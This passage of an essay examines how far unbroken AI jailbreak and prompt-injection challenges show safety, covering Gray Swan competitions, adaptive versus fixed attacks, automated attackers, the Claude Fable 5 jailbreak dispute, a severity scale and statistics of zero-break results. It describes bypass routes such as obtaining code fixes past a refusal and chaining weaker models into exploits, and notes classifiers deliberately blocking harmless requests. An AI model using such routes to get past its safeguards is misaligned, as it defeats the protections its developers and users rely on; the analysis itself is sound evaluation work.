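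A break is more likely than the formula suggests if attackers learn or share what works. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on all the models. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. In the 2025 agent competition, the researchers collected 4,700 of the best attacks. When tested with these, most models failed in nearly every scenario within ten queries, as did two models that had not been in the competition. An attacker who starts with such a collection has a much higher chance of success than the published rate.

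Chance also affects the results, because a model can respond differently to the same text. Successful attacks often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. For the more robust models, at least half worked again. An attack that works only some of the time is still dangerous, like an unreliable exploit at Pwn2Own, but a participant who saw it fail once might have given up on it.

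Near-identical attempts can inflate the totals here too. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but still counted an attack with one word changed as new. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model separately on successful attacks from two automated tools, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. At its worst, the model trained on the larger collection failed against new attacks in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other. The researchers partly blamed tools that keep rewording the same trick. The test was small, but three of its four set-ups showed the same pattern.

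The break rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the prompt injection competition, participants could try an attack privately before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Breaks made up 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. Participants had more information than real attackers usually would, because they could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the rates are averages over all participants, and a skilled attacker will do better than average. The rates are therefore an upper bound only for attackers about as skilled as the average participant.

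### People, fixed tests and automated search

Many developers test their defences against a fixed list of known attacks, which is much cheaper than a competition. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one defence, the rate rose from 2% on a fixed test to 96% with adapted attacks.

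The results for GPT-5 Mini show most clearly how fixed tests can mislead. The standard attack never worked on the model, either with no added defence or with any of seven defences, so all eight set-ups would have counted as unbroken on that test alone. An automated search that revised its attacks in response to the results broke the same set-ups in between 47% and 81% of cases.

The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked ten models, with and without five of the defences. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, at least one person succeeded in every one, and the search succeeded in 69%. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People's advantage therefore came largely from their numbers. The search had one run per scenario,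 and Nasr and colleagues thought that repeated runs would have improved its score significantly.

Their contest also shows that comparing success rates can be unreliable. In one challenge, 28.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence, and 43.7% succeeded with a defence called Spotlighting. The defence may have made the model weaker, but it seems at least as likely that the difference came from who attacked each version and how much practice they had. Participants did not know which versions had a defence.

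### A few people find most of the breaks

In the prompt injection competition, the top 50 of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successful attacks. If their share was the same for every model, the other 414 participants found only about seven of the roughly 60 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. If those 50 had not taken part, the model might have come close to finishing the competition unbroken.

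In the 2025 agent competition, the top five participants all finished with 924 unique breaks, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. Since 924 is 21 times 44, each of them had probably broken 21 models in all 44 scenarios and had nothing left to break. Their scores better indicate what a determined attacker could do than the average success rate of a few per cent. Most people who enter find nothing. In one set of Gray Swan's totals, covering 26 models, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants had broken anything.

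Skilled attackers do not always have technical credentials. Fredrikson said that the best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, the kind of amateur that OpenAI's vetting might deter. But he told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because attacks on agents take more technical expertise. A falling break rate might therefore mean that models have become more robust, that the best attackers have lost interest, or both.

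### AI systems as participants

Nasr and colleagues concluded in October 2025 that automated attacks could not yet replace people. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an AI system it had trained to attack models while other models learned to resist it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company built the system partly because existing red-teaming methods do not scale. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of attack scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

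The two comparisons used different scenarios and different people, so they do not measure how much automated attacks improved in nine months. But organisers can no longer assume that a crowd of people will find what the best automated attacker would. OpenAI has kept GPT-Red in-house (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*), so ordinary contestants cannot use it. Surviving an open competition is therefore only weak evidence that a model would withstand an attacker with a similar system.

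AI also makes it harder to say how many participants a contest had, because one person with a good automated tool may do more than hundreds of casual entrants. Kahn reports that Gray Swan's rules require a human to drive each AI agent being tested, and that the company bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. This is sensible for safety, but if the rule also stops people from leaving an attacking agent to work alone overnight, it excludes something a real attacker could do. Organisers could make the results easier to interpret by reporting human hours and computing costs separately.

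### When the win condition is too loose

FEAL survived a contest because its designers demanded too much of an attacker. Organisers of open AI competitions can instead demand too little, so that harmless behaviour counts as a break. At DEF CON, one category was getting a chatbot to claim to be sentient. In the 2025 agent competition, Gray Swan cited an agent doing all of a student's homework as an example of breaking its instructions. That may well violate a tutoring company's policy, but it is far less serious than revealing medical records, and both count as one break unless the organiser scores severity.

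The prompt injection competition counted an attack as successful only if it was also concealed from the user, which lowered the success rates considerably. Attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final answer met the concealment conditions in only about half of those cases, so the published rate was 8.5%. Without these conditions, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 would have been about 2% instead of 0.5%. Neither way of counting is obviously the right one, since an attack that the user notices can still do damage if the agent has already sent money.

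Automated judges also introduce errors. The organisers of the 2025 competition used a stricter judge to select attacks for later testing, so some of the original breaks were presumably marginal. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers can learn to exploit the scoring, as happened in Anthropic's invited programme.

A competition may also test something weaker than the product people use. For the late 2025 competition, Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off the filters that some of them normally place around their models. Participants therefore broke the models themselves, and some of those attacks might have failed against the finished products. Indirect Prompt Injection Black partly fixes this because its targets are production agents, including the software around the model.

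## Claude Fable 5 and the claim of no universal jailbreak

In Gray Swan's competitions, a single policy violation counts as a break. Anthropic used a much higher threshold when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and announced that an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. Three days later, the US government restricted the model because of a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow. The government and Anthropic disagreed more about whether the model's behavior mattered than about what the model had done.

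### What the 1,000 hours covered

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners. Anyone could use Fable 5, which has classifiers that screen for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, usually answers the requests they flag.

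Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models gives details missing from the headline. Participants spent the 1,000 hours attacking Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had given safeguards similar but not identical to those of Fable 5. The 1,000-hour figure is an estimate based on about 100,000 attempts. A separate private bounty covered Fable 5 itself and received 2,000 submissions. If each submission was a single attempt, and people worked at the public bounty's pace of about 100 attempts an hour, the private bounty involved only 20 hours of work.

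| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks for specific tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions about cyberattacks; partial success on longer tasks |
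| Trajectory Labs, a private firm | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another approach | An exploit for a Firefox flaw and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 jailbreaks that were already public | No harmful answers |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 |

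The unnamed partner and the UK institute both tested the final safeguards with single questions. None of the 30 public jailbreaks the partner tried worked, but the institute's experts developed a working one within hours. Nasr and colleagues had found the same gap between fixed tests and attacks adapted to the target.

The institute then spent about two more days extending its attack to longer tasks, in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. It sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps but could not reliably get it to complete a whole task. Testing was still under way when Anthropic launched the model. The institute warned that these times do not show how robust Fable 5's safeguards are compared with others, because it had to adapt its methods to a new setting.

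Anthropic mentioned the institute's progress in its launch announcement and listed the bounty's limits in the system card. Participants could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's API. They also could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked, which real attackers can do.

Even without these limits, 1,000 hours is not very long. In the open demonstration of February 2025, participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If people found them at the same rate here, 1,000 hours would produce none about 76% of the time. The bounty alone therefore could not show that the new safeguards were harder to break than the system broken in that demonstration.

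### From the launch to the shutdown

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for jailbreaking AI models, claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions shortly after its launch. Pliny posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. Anthropic said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

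Anthropic may well have been right that the answers were harmless, but its definition of a jailbreak is narrower than the usual one, which does not require the answers to be dangerous. Anthropic also argued that Pliny had overcome only the model's own refusals, not the separate classifiers, but three weeks later it listed the model's training to refuse dangerous requests among its safeguards. Calling Pliny's result a harmless jailbreak would have been clearer.

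Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a report in which it had jailbroken the model, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. By its account, officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that the government then called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without giving details.

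According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the export-control directive barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

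### How serious the Amazon finding was

Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a pioneer of bug bounties, to review Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. Amazon's researchers had tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but the researchers still obtained fixes and, after some manual work, scripts that tested them.

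Moussouris denied that this was a bypass. In her view, the researchers had made the kind of request that defenders make every day, and a model that could not meet it would be worse at fixing software. But Kahn (2026) notes in *Fix this code* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to learn where the flaws are.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could review code similarly and that defenders needed the best tools. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders value these models than of what Amazon found.

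Anthropic accepted that the finding was real but considered it minor. On 12 June, it described a demonstration that identified a few simple, previously known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could write the same code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also find all the same flaws. Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

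The administration was more concerned about the safeguards than about these particular flaws. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays the account of David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks argued that Anthropic could hardly call a way around the guardrails unimportant, because it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos.

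Sacks would have been right if the technique had unlocked the capabilities that make Mythos dangerous. The published evidence suggests it didn't, because much weaker models produced the same results. But that comparison cannot fully answer the administration's concern. If the code Amazon tested contained only flaws that any good model can find, the test could not show whether the technique would also expose flaws that only Mythos can find. Settling the question would require trying the technique on much harder code.

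The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. According to Tom's Hardware, the news outlet Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published on 26 June, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took no side on how serious the finding was. It attributed the dispute over severity to the lack of an established process for assessing it. CNAS proposed that two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, take in reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models across the industry and assess the risk. Depending on the result, the government's response would range from asking for a patch to cutting off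 public access.

This seems the most useful of the four positions. In June, the public had to choose between believing a company with a commercial interest in keeping its model available and a government that had not published its evidence. Moussouris was more independent, but she got the report from Anthropic. An agency that reproduced the attack and ran the same test on rival models could have checked Anthropic's central claim directly, perhaps before anyone shut the model down.

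### The safety margin

Anthropic said on 30 June that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose every request has a danger score from 0 to 100, and real harm starts at 70. A classifier that blocked only requests above 70 would let some harmful ones through by mistake, so Anthropic sets it to block everything above, say, 40. Someone who gets an answer to a request that scores 50 has beaten the classifier without obtaining anything dangerous.

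On this basis, Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the safety margin, or sometimes to an ambiguous one, but not to anything clearly harmful.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific kind of harmful behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours.

Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then, including Amazon's, in the first group. The distinction is reasonable because a developer that blocks more than it needs to should not get a worse record than one that blocks less. If Anthropic had let Fable 5 review code for flaws from the start, Amazon's researchers would have had no block to bypass.

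However, outsiders could not have applied these categories before the dispute. Anthropic had announced at launch that its safeguards were deliberately cautious and would block some harmless requests, but users who see a refusal cannot tell whether Anthropic considers the request dangerous or merely close to dangerous. In its system card, Anthropic had distinguished only between universal jailbreaks and those that work on a specific task. It publicly introduced the minor category after Amazon had produced a finding that Anthropic classified as minor.

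Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was partly right, because the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The security benefit was probably small, because when the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws.

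### What a reader would have believed

Anthropic's launch claim that no single method worked across most cyber tasks and Amazon's finding of a method that worked on one kind of task can both be true. Suppose a model should refuse 20 kinds of task, and attackers know 20 jailbreaks, each of which works on a different kind and no other. The attackers can get help with all 20 kinds, even though no universal jailbreak exists.

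The remaining protection in such a case depends on how long each narrow jailbreak takes to find. The public bounty produced two in about 1,000 hours. At that rate, 20 would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. If each took a day, 20 would take less than a month. Moussouris's account suggests that Amazon's technique was easy to find, although it also produced less than the bounty required.

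A bounty participant who found Amazon's technique might have won nothing. Anthropic based the tasks on exploiting flaws, writing ransomware and worms, and breaking into systems, so finding flaws in code was not enough. In Telegram's contest, x7mz likewise found a serious weakness that could not win the prize. The bounty's result therefore gave little evidence about whether people could get Fable 5 to find flaws, which turned out to be what mattered to the government.

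Reporters read the claim in two ways on launch day. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak but had not specified whether testers had found partial ones. SecurityWeek wrote that external red-teamers had failed to find "critical bypasses". Many readers would probably also have taken "no universal jailbreak" to mean "no critical bypasses", because "no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours" sounds like a general statement about how hard the model is to misuse. They would also have assumed that the testers had spent those hours on Fable 5.

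An expert could have corrected both impressions by reading the system card, which reports the two narrow jailbreaks and names the model that participants attacked. Anthropic therefore disclosed more than most organisers do. But for the announcement, it chose the figure that combined the longest testing time with the most demanding definition of a break.

The definition of a universal jailbreak varied between documents. The launch announcement defined it as one that let people use the model as if it had no safeguards. The system card said it had to unblock most or all cyber tasks, while the post of 30 June said it had to unblock only a wide range of harmful behaviours. The UK institute's early jailbreak, which got answers to single questions in several areas of cyberattack, clearly fails the strictest of these definitions but might meet the loosest.

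Anthropic also dropped qualifications when it repeated the claim. At launch, it said that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far" and mentioned the institute's progress. Its statement of 12 June said that no testers had yet found a universal jailbreak, without mentioning the type of task or the institute's progress, though it said that someone would probably find one eventually.

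### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: none or "informational" (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

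Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Other available models or tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many different targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | It works on only one flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work and skill with AI models does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
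| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain the technique? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

They add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise that level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, however, they skip the other axes and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model and got it to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. Today the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would give the attacker no added capability and would be rated CJS-0.

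Amazon's finding would probably be CJS-0 by Anthropic's account, since other models could do everything in the report. The administration would presumably score it higher for capability gain. The scale helps because it narrows a vague argument about whether a jailbreak was "serious" to whether attackers could have got the same help elsewhere, which people can test.

CNAS's proposal also has four axes, three of which are similar to those in Anthropic's scale. The fourth, depth, has no direct counterpart there. It measures whether a jailbreak works for a single question, throughout a conversation or on long tasks that the model carries out as an agent. By this measure, the UK institute made substantial progress in its two or three days with Fable 5, but a plain statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak omits that progress.

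### Whether a developer could define breaks away

The rule that assessors may not lower a score offers some protection against a developer that wants a clean record, but little if the developer also decides the scores that go into the sum. The capability gain score matters most, because the other scores count only if it is above zero. A technique with top marks on every other axis is still rated CJS-0 if the assessor gives its capability gain a 0 instead of a 1.

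A jailbreak can also score zero for capability gain because the test was too easy to show one, which may have happened in Amazon's case. To assess a technique fairly, someone would have to try it on difficult tasks before giving it a zero. Otherwise, a researcher who stops early, perhaps out of caution, will make the safeguards look better than they are.

Comparing a model with its rivals is also a poor way to judge whether the industry's safeguards are good enough. Suppose two companies release equally capable models whose safeguards are equally easy to bypass. Each company can say that jailbreaks of its model add no capability, because attackers could get the same help from the other. Both would have a clean record, although attackers would be much better off than if both sets of safeguards worked. The comparison does make sense for deciding whether to shut down one of the models, because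 attackers could switch to the other.

The discoverability axis makes sense for deciding what to fix first, since a secret technique is less urgent than one anybody can copy from a website. But the same weakness gets a lower score if the person who found it tells only the developer. A universal jailbreak that experts took months to find and kept confidential might not be rated critical. If a company reported only that it knew of no critical jailbreaks, outsiders would not learn that this one existed.

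On balance, the scale is useful for sorting reports but could be misleading when used to summarise them. Developers could largely avoid this problem by publishing each jailbreak's score on every axis, naming the models they used for comparison, and letting an outside body, such as the one CNAS proposed, check the scores. Anthropic has opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but it reviews the submissions itself.

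### Fable 5.1 and a weaker claim

By September 2026, Anthropic was using the scale in its public claims. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, says that Anthropic had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for the new model, and that this was still true of Fable 5. The older claim was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The newer one is weaker, because Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover, easy to turn into an attack, and effective on a model that gives attackers a lot of extra help. One outside tester, Trajectory Labs, separately reported finding no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1.

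Anthropic also changed what the model may do. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for flaws in source code but still blocks looking for them in compiled programs, which attackers more often need to do. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June would therefore no longer count as a break of any kind. Less than three months after the government restricted a model over this behaviour, its successor offered it as a normal feature, which supports Anthropic's view that the behaviour was not very dangerous. The change also shows that a developer can reduce the number of breaks by changing the rules, even if it has a good reason to change them, as Anthropic did.

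Trajectory Labs' results are a harder case for deciding what should count as a break. The firm spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1, sent over 6,500 requests and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that Fable 5.1 had given only help that the company's policy allows.

| Candidate breaks | Outcome | Anthropic's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fable 5.1 identified and repaired a flaw | Permitted use |
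| 6 | No working exploit | The individual requests were permitted |
| 4 | A working exploit, with help from a less capable model | The other model supplied the critical steps |

In the last four cases, the testers ended up with a working exploit. Anthropic has good arguments for not treating these cases as serious. All the flaws were publicly documented, and the successful approaches took a lot of manual work and did not carry over to other tasks. Anthropic also expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results alone. This last argument matters most because, if it is right, Fable 5.1 added nothing. It is only an expectation, but someone could test it by giving the weaker model the same four tasks without Fable 5.1's help.

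The June bounty had a similar restriction. Participants could use other models, but the model under attack had to do all the key intellectual work. This rule ensures that the result reflects what that model can do. Real attackers, however, need only a working exploit and can combine as many models as they like. A challenge that doesn't count such combinations can end unbroken even though the model is a useful part of an attack.

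Other tests of Fable 5.1 gave Anthropic more support. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for none of 100 harmful questions and for 2 of 100 questions that could serve either attackers or defenders. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. In Anthropic's own automated test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

In November 2026, Anthropic nevertheless paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause is consistent with its earlier claims. The same jailbreak is more useful to an attacker on a more capable model, so safeguards that were good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next, even if nobody has found a new way past them.

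## What the cases share and how far an unbroken result should move us

In most of the eight cases, people working outside the challenge, or after it, found weaknesses that its result had given no hint of.

| Challenge | Main exclusion | Time | Who took part | Result | What emerged later or elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram's two contests | Intercepting the users' exchange (first); ordinary chats (second) | 2½ months, then 3 | Anyone; numbers unpublished | No winner | A flaw that let the server read Secret Chats; a theoretical padding flaw |
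| SIKE in NIST's competition | Almost none | Over 4 years | Cryptographers, few of whom knew the relevant theorem | Survived three rounds | A full break in about an hour |
| Chrome at Pwn2Own, 2009–2011 | Any exploit not ready for a booked slot | A short slot per entrant | Nobody attacked Chrome in 2010 or 2011 | Unbroken | Three successful attacks in one week of 2012 |
| Swiss Post, 2019 | Voters' devices, social engineering; no direct route to the back end | 4 weeks | 3,186 registered; about a third logged in | No vote manipulated | Three serious flaws in the code and documents |
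| Anthropic's invited programme, 2024 | Partial jailbreaks did not count as a break | 2 months | 183 active participants | No universal jailbreak | One universal jailbreak in a week-long open round, on a different version |
| OpenAI's biology bounties | Attacks that need several prompts (GPT-5.5) | 3 months for GPT-5.5 | Vetted researchers; numbers unpublished | OpenAI has not said | Nothing public |
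| Gray Swan's agent competition, 2025 | Very little: one policy violation was enough | 1 month | Almost 2,000 people | Every model broken | The best attacks also beat two models from outside the competition |
| Claude Fable 5 bounty, 2026 | Narrow jailbreaks | About 1,000 hours, on an older model | Numbers unpublished | No universal jailbreak | A narrow jailbreak that led the US government to restrict the model |

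These cases can't show how often an unbroken result misleads people, because challenges tend to become well known when something goes wrong afterwards. They do show how a challenge can miss a flaw. Telegram's rules left no way to win with the server flaw. The attack on SIKE would have counted under NIST's rules, but for years nobody thought of it. At Pwn2Own in 2011, a team exploited a flaw that Chrome shared with the BlackBerry browser, but did so on the BlackBerry, so Chrome remained unbroken.

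### A model with three chances

Suppose a system has a flaw that a real attacker could use. The challenge will reveal it only if the rules allow and count the attack, somebody finds it, and the finding ends up on the record. Call the chance of the first c, for coverage. The chance that participants find a flaw that is within scope is d, for discovery. The chance that the finder then reports it and the organiser accepts it as a break is r, for reporting. The chance that the challenge ends unbroken despite the flaw is then

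P(unbroken | flaw) = 1 − cdr.

A system with no flaw always survives, as long as the organiser doesn't record false breaks. If p is the chance of a flaw before the challenge, Bayes' rule gives the chance afterwards:

P(flaw | unbroken) = p(1 − cdr) / (1 − p × cdr).

If half of 1,000 systems are flawed, and c is 0.6, d is 0.7 and r is 1, participants break 42% of the flawed systems, or 210. The other 290 flawed systems survive along with the 500 sound ones, so about 37% of the 790 survivors are flawed. Surviving the challenge therefore lowers the chance that a system is flawed from 50% to 37%, which is some evidence that it is sound, but much less than most announcements imply.

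| Coverage c | Discovery d | Reporting r | Chance of a flaw after an unbroken result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 23% |
| Any | 0 | Any | 50% |

The last row is Chrome in 2010. The third row assumes that participants are certain to find any flaw within scope. The chance that a flaw exists still falls only to 29%, because 40% of the flaws are out of scope, and extra hours of attack within the same rules cannot lower it further.

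A discovery chance of 0.7 roughly fits Anthropic's invited programme, which would have had a 72% chance of finding a universal jailbreak at the open round's rate. Doubling the hours would raise the discovery chance from 70% to 92%, but with coverage of 0.6, the chance of a flaw after an unbroken result would fall only from 37% to 31%. It would fall to 23% if the organiser instead used the extra hours to test the excluded attacks, with the same 70% chance of finding a flaw there.

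Exclusions weaken an unbroken result more when a system has several flaws, because one exclusion can hide them all. If three flaws fall in or out of scope independently, the chance of missing all three is 0.58³, or about 20%. If one exclusion covers all three or none of them, the chance is 42%. In Swiss Post's test, exploiting either of the two flaws in universal verifiability required control of a server that participants could hardly reach, so the rules hid both.

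The same calculation is simpler in odds: an unbroken result multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − cdr, which is 0.58 in the first example. With coverage of 0.6, it can never multiply them by less than 0.4, however good the participants are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this type of limit the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can shift belief on a fixed testing budget. Kaur argues that a test should be judged by how differently it would turn out for a safe system and an unsafe one, and that a high attack success rate is no substitute for this.

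The starting figure of 50% is only an illustration. With the same challenge, someone who began at 10% would end at 6%, and someone who began at 90% at 84%. For jailbreaks, a high starting figure is reasonable, since Davies says that his team had broken every model it tested. Someone who starts at 99% is still at 98% after the unbroken result. For systems like these, it is more useful to ask how much work an attacker needs to find a flaw than whether one exists.

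### Zero breaks in 3,000 hours

Statisticians have a shortcut for setting an upper limit on an event's rate when none has been observed. Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of λ per hour, with each hour independent of the others. The chance that nobody finds one in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. So if the true rate were above 3/T, there would have been less than a 5% chance of finding none.

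This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report that an operation has had no complications. After n patients without a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/n.

Anthropic announced that participants in its invited programme had spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. A thousand hours is 25 weeks of full-time work for one person, or one week for 25 people. None of the 183 participants succeeded, so the success rate per person could be as high as about 1.6%. Among 1,000 similar people putting in similar time, as many as 16 might succeed.

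In the open round that followed, participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, and the winner was one of 339 people counted, or 0.3%. Both rates are well within the limits set by the invited programme, which hadn't ruled out an hourly rate nearly four times as high. The two rounds therefore don't contradict each other, even if we ignore the changes Anthropic made between them.

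The comparison changes if all four people who passed every level count as having broken the system. That is one break per 925 hours, slightly over the hourly limit. It is also 1.2% of participants, which is still under the per-participant limit. Whether the open round looks surprising therefore depends on what counts as a break and whether breaks are measured per hour or per participant.

An attack may need one person to work on it for a long time, so many short attempts can't always replace a long one. Each winner of the open round needed at least 33 hours. If 3,000 people had each tried for an hour, they would have matched the hours Anthropic first advertised for its invited programme, but none would have got far enough to win. The 183 active people in that programme averaged about 26 hours each, if they did nearly all the work. The 1.6% limit therefore applies to people who work for about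 26 hours, and is only weak evidence about someone who would work for 200.

The hours or people also don't count as independent trials if, as Schneier warned, they all try the same things. In both cases the rule gives a limit that is too low.

Results are hardest to carry over from one system version to another. The figure of one per 1,000 hours describes a prototype that was too restrictive to use, and adjusting the hours can't turn it into a figure for a later version. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) raises the same problem for attack success rates, examining when they measure a system's safety at all.

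Readers can also easily mistake the limit for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8%. But doctors already knew that the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. Winkler and his colleagues assumed that the new one was probably similar and got an upper limit of 0.11%.

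Winkler and colleagues also tried several starting assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral, and the upper limit ranged from almost zero to 1.8% depending on which one they used. Because there is no neutral way to read data that contain no events, they recommend being open about what one believed beforehand. The background knowledge in their example was reassuring, but what we know about AI safeguards mostly isn't.

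A clean record is still strong evidence against common failures. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of a certain kind of prompt, 300 independent prompts will expose it 95% of the time. If it does so for one prompt in 10,000, the same test will expose it only 3% of the time. Kaur finds a calculable threshold for the rate of harm above which a benchmark of modest size can provide good evidence of safety, and a clean result can even outweigh a single reproduced failure. Below that threshold, where attackers deliberately look for rare failures, no fixed benchmark of feasible size can provide good evidence of safety.

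### Even odds of surviving as long again

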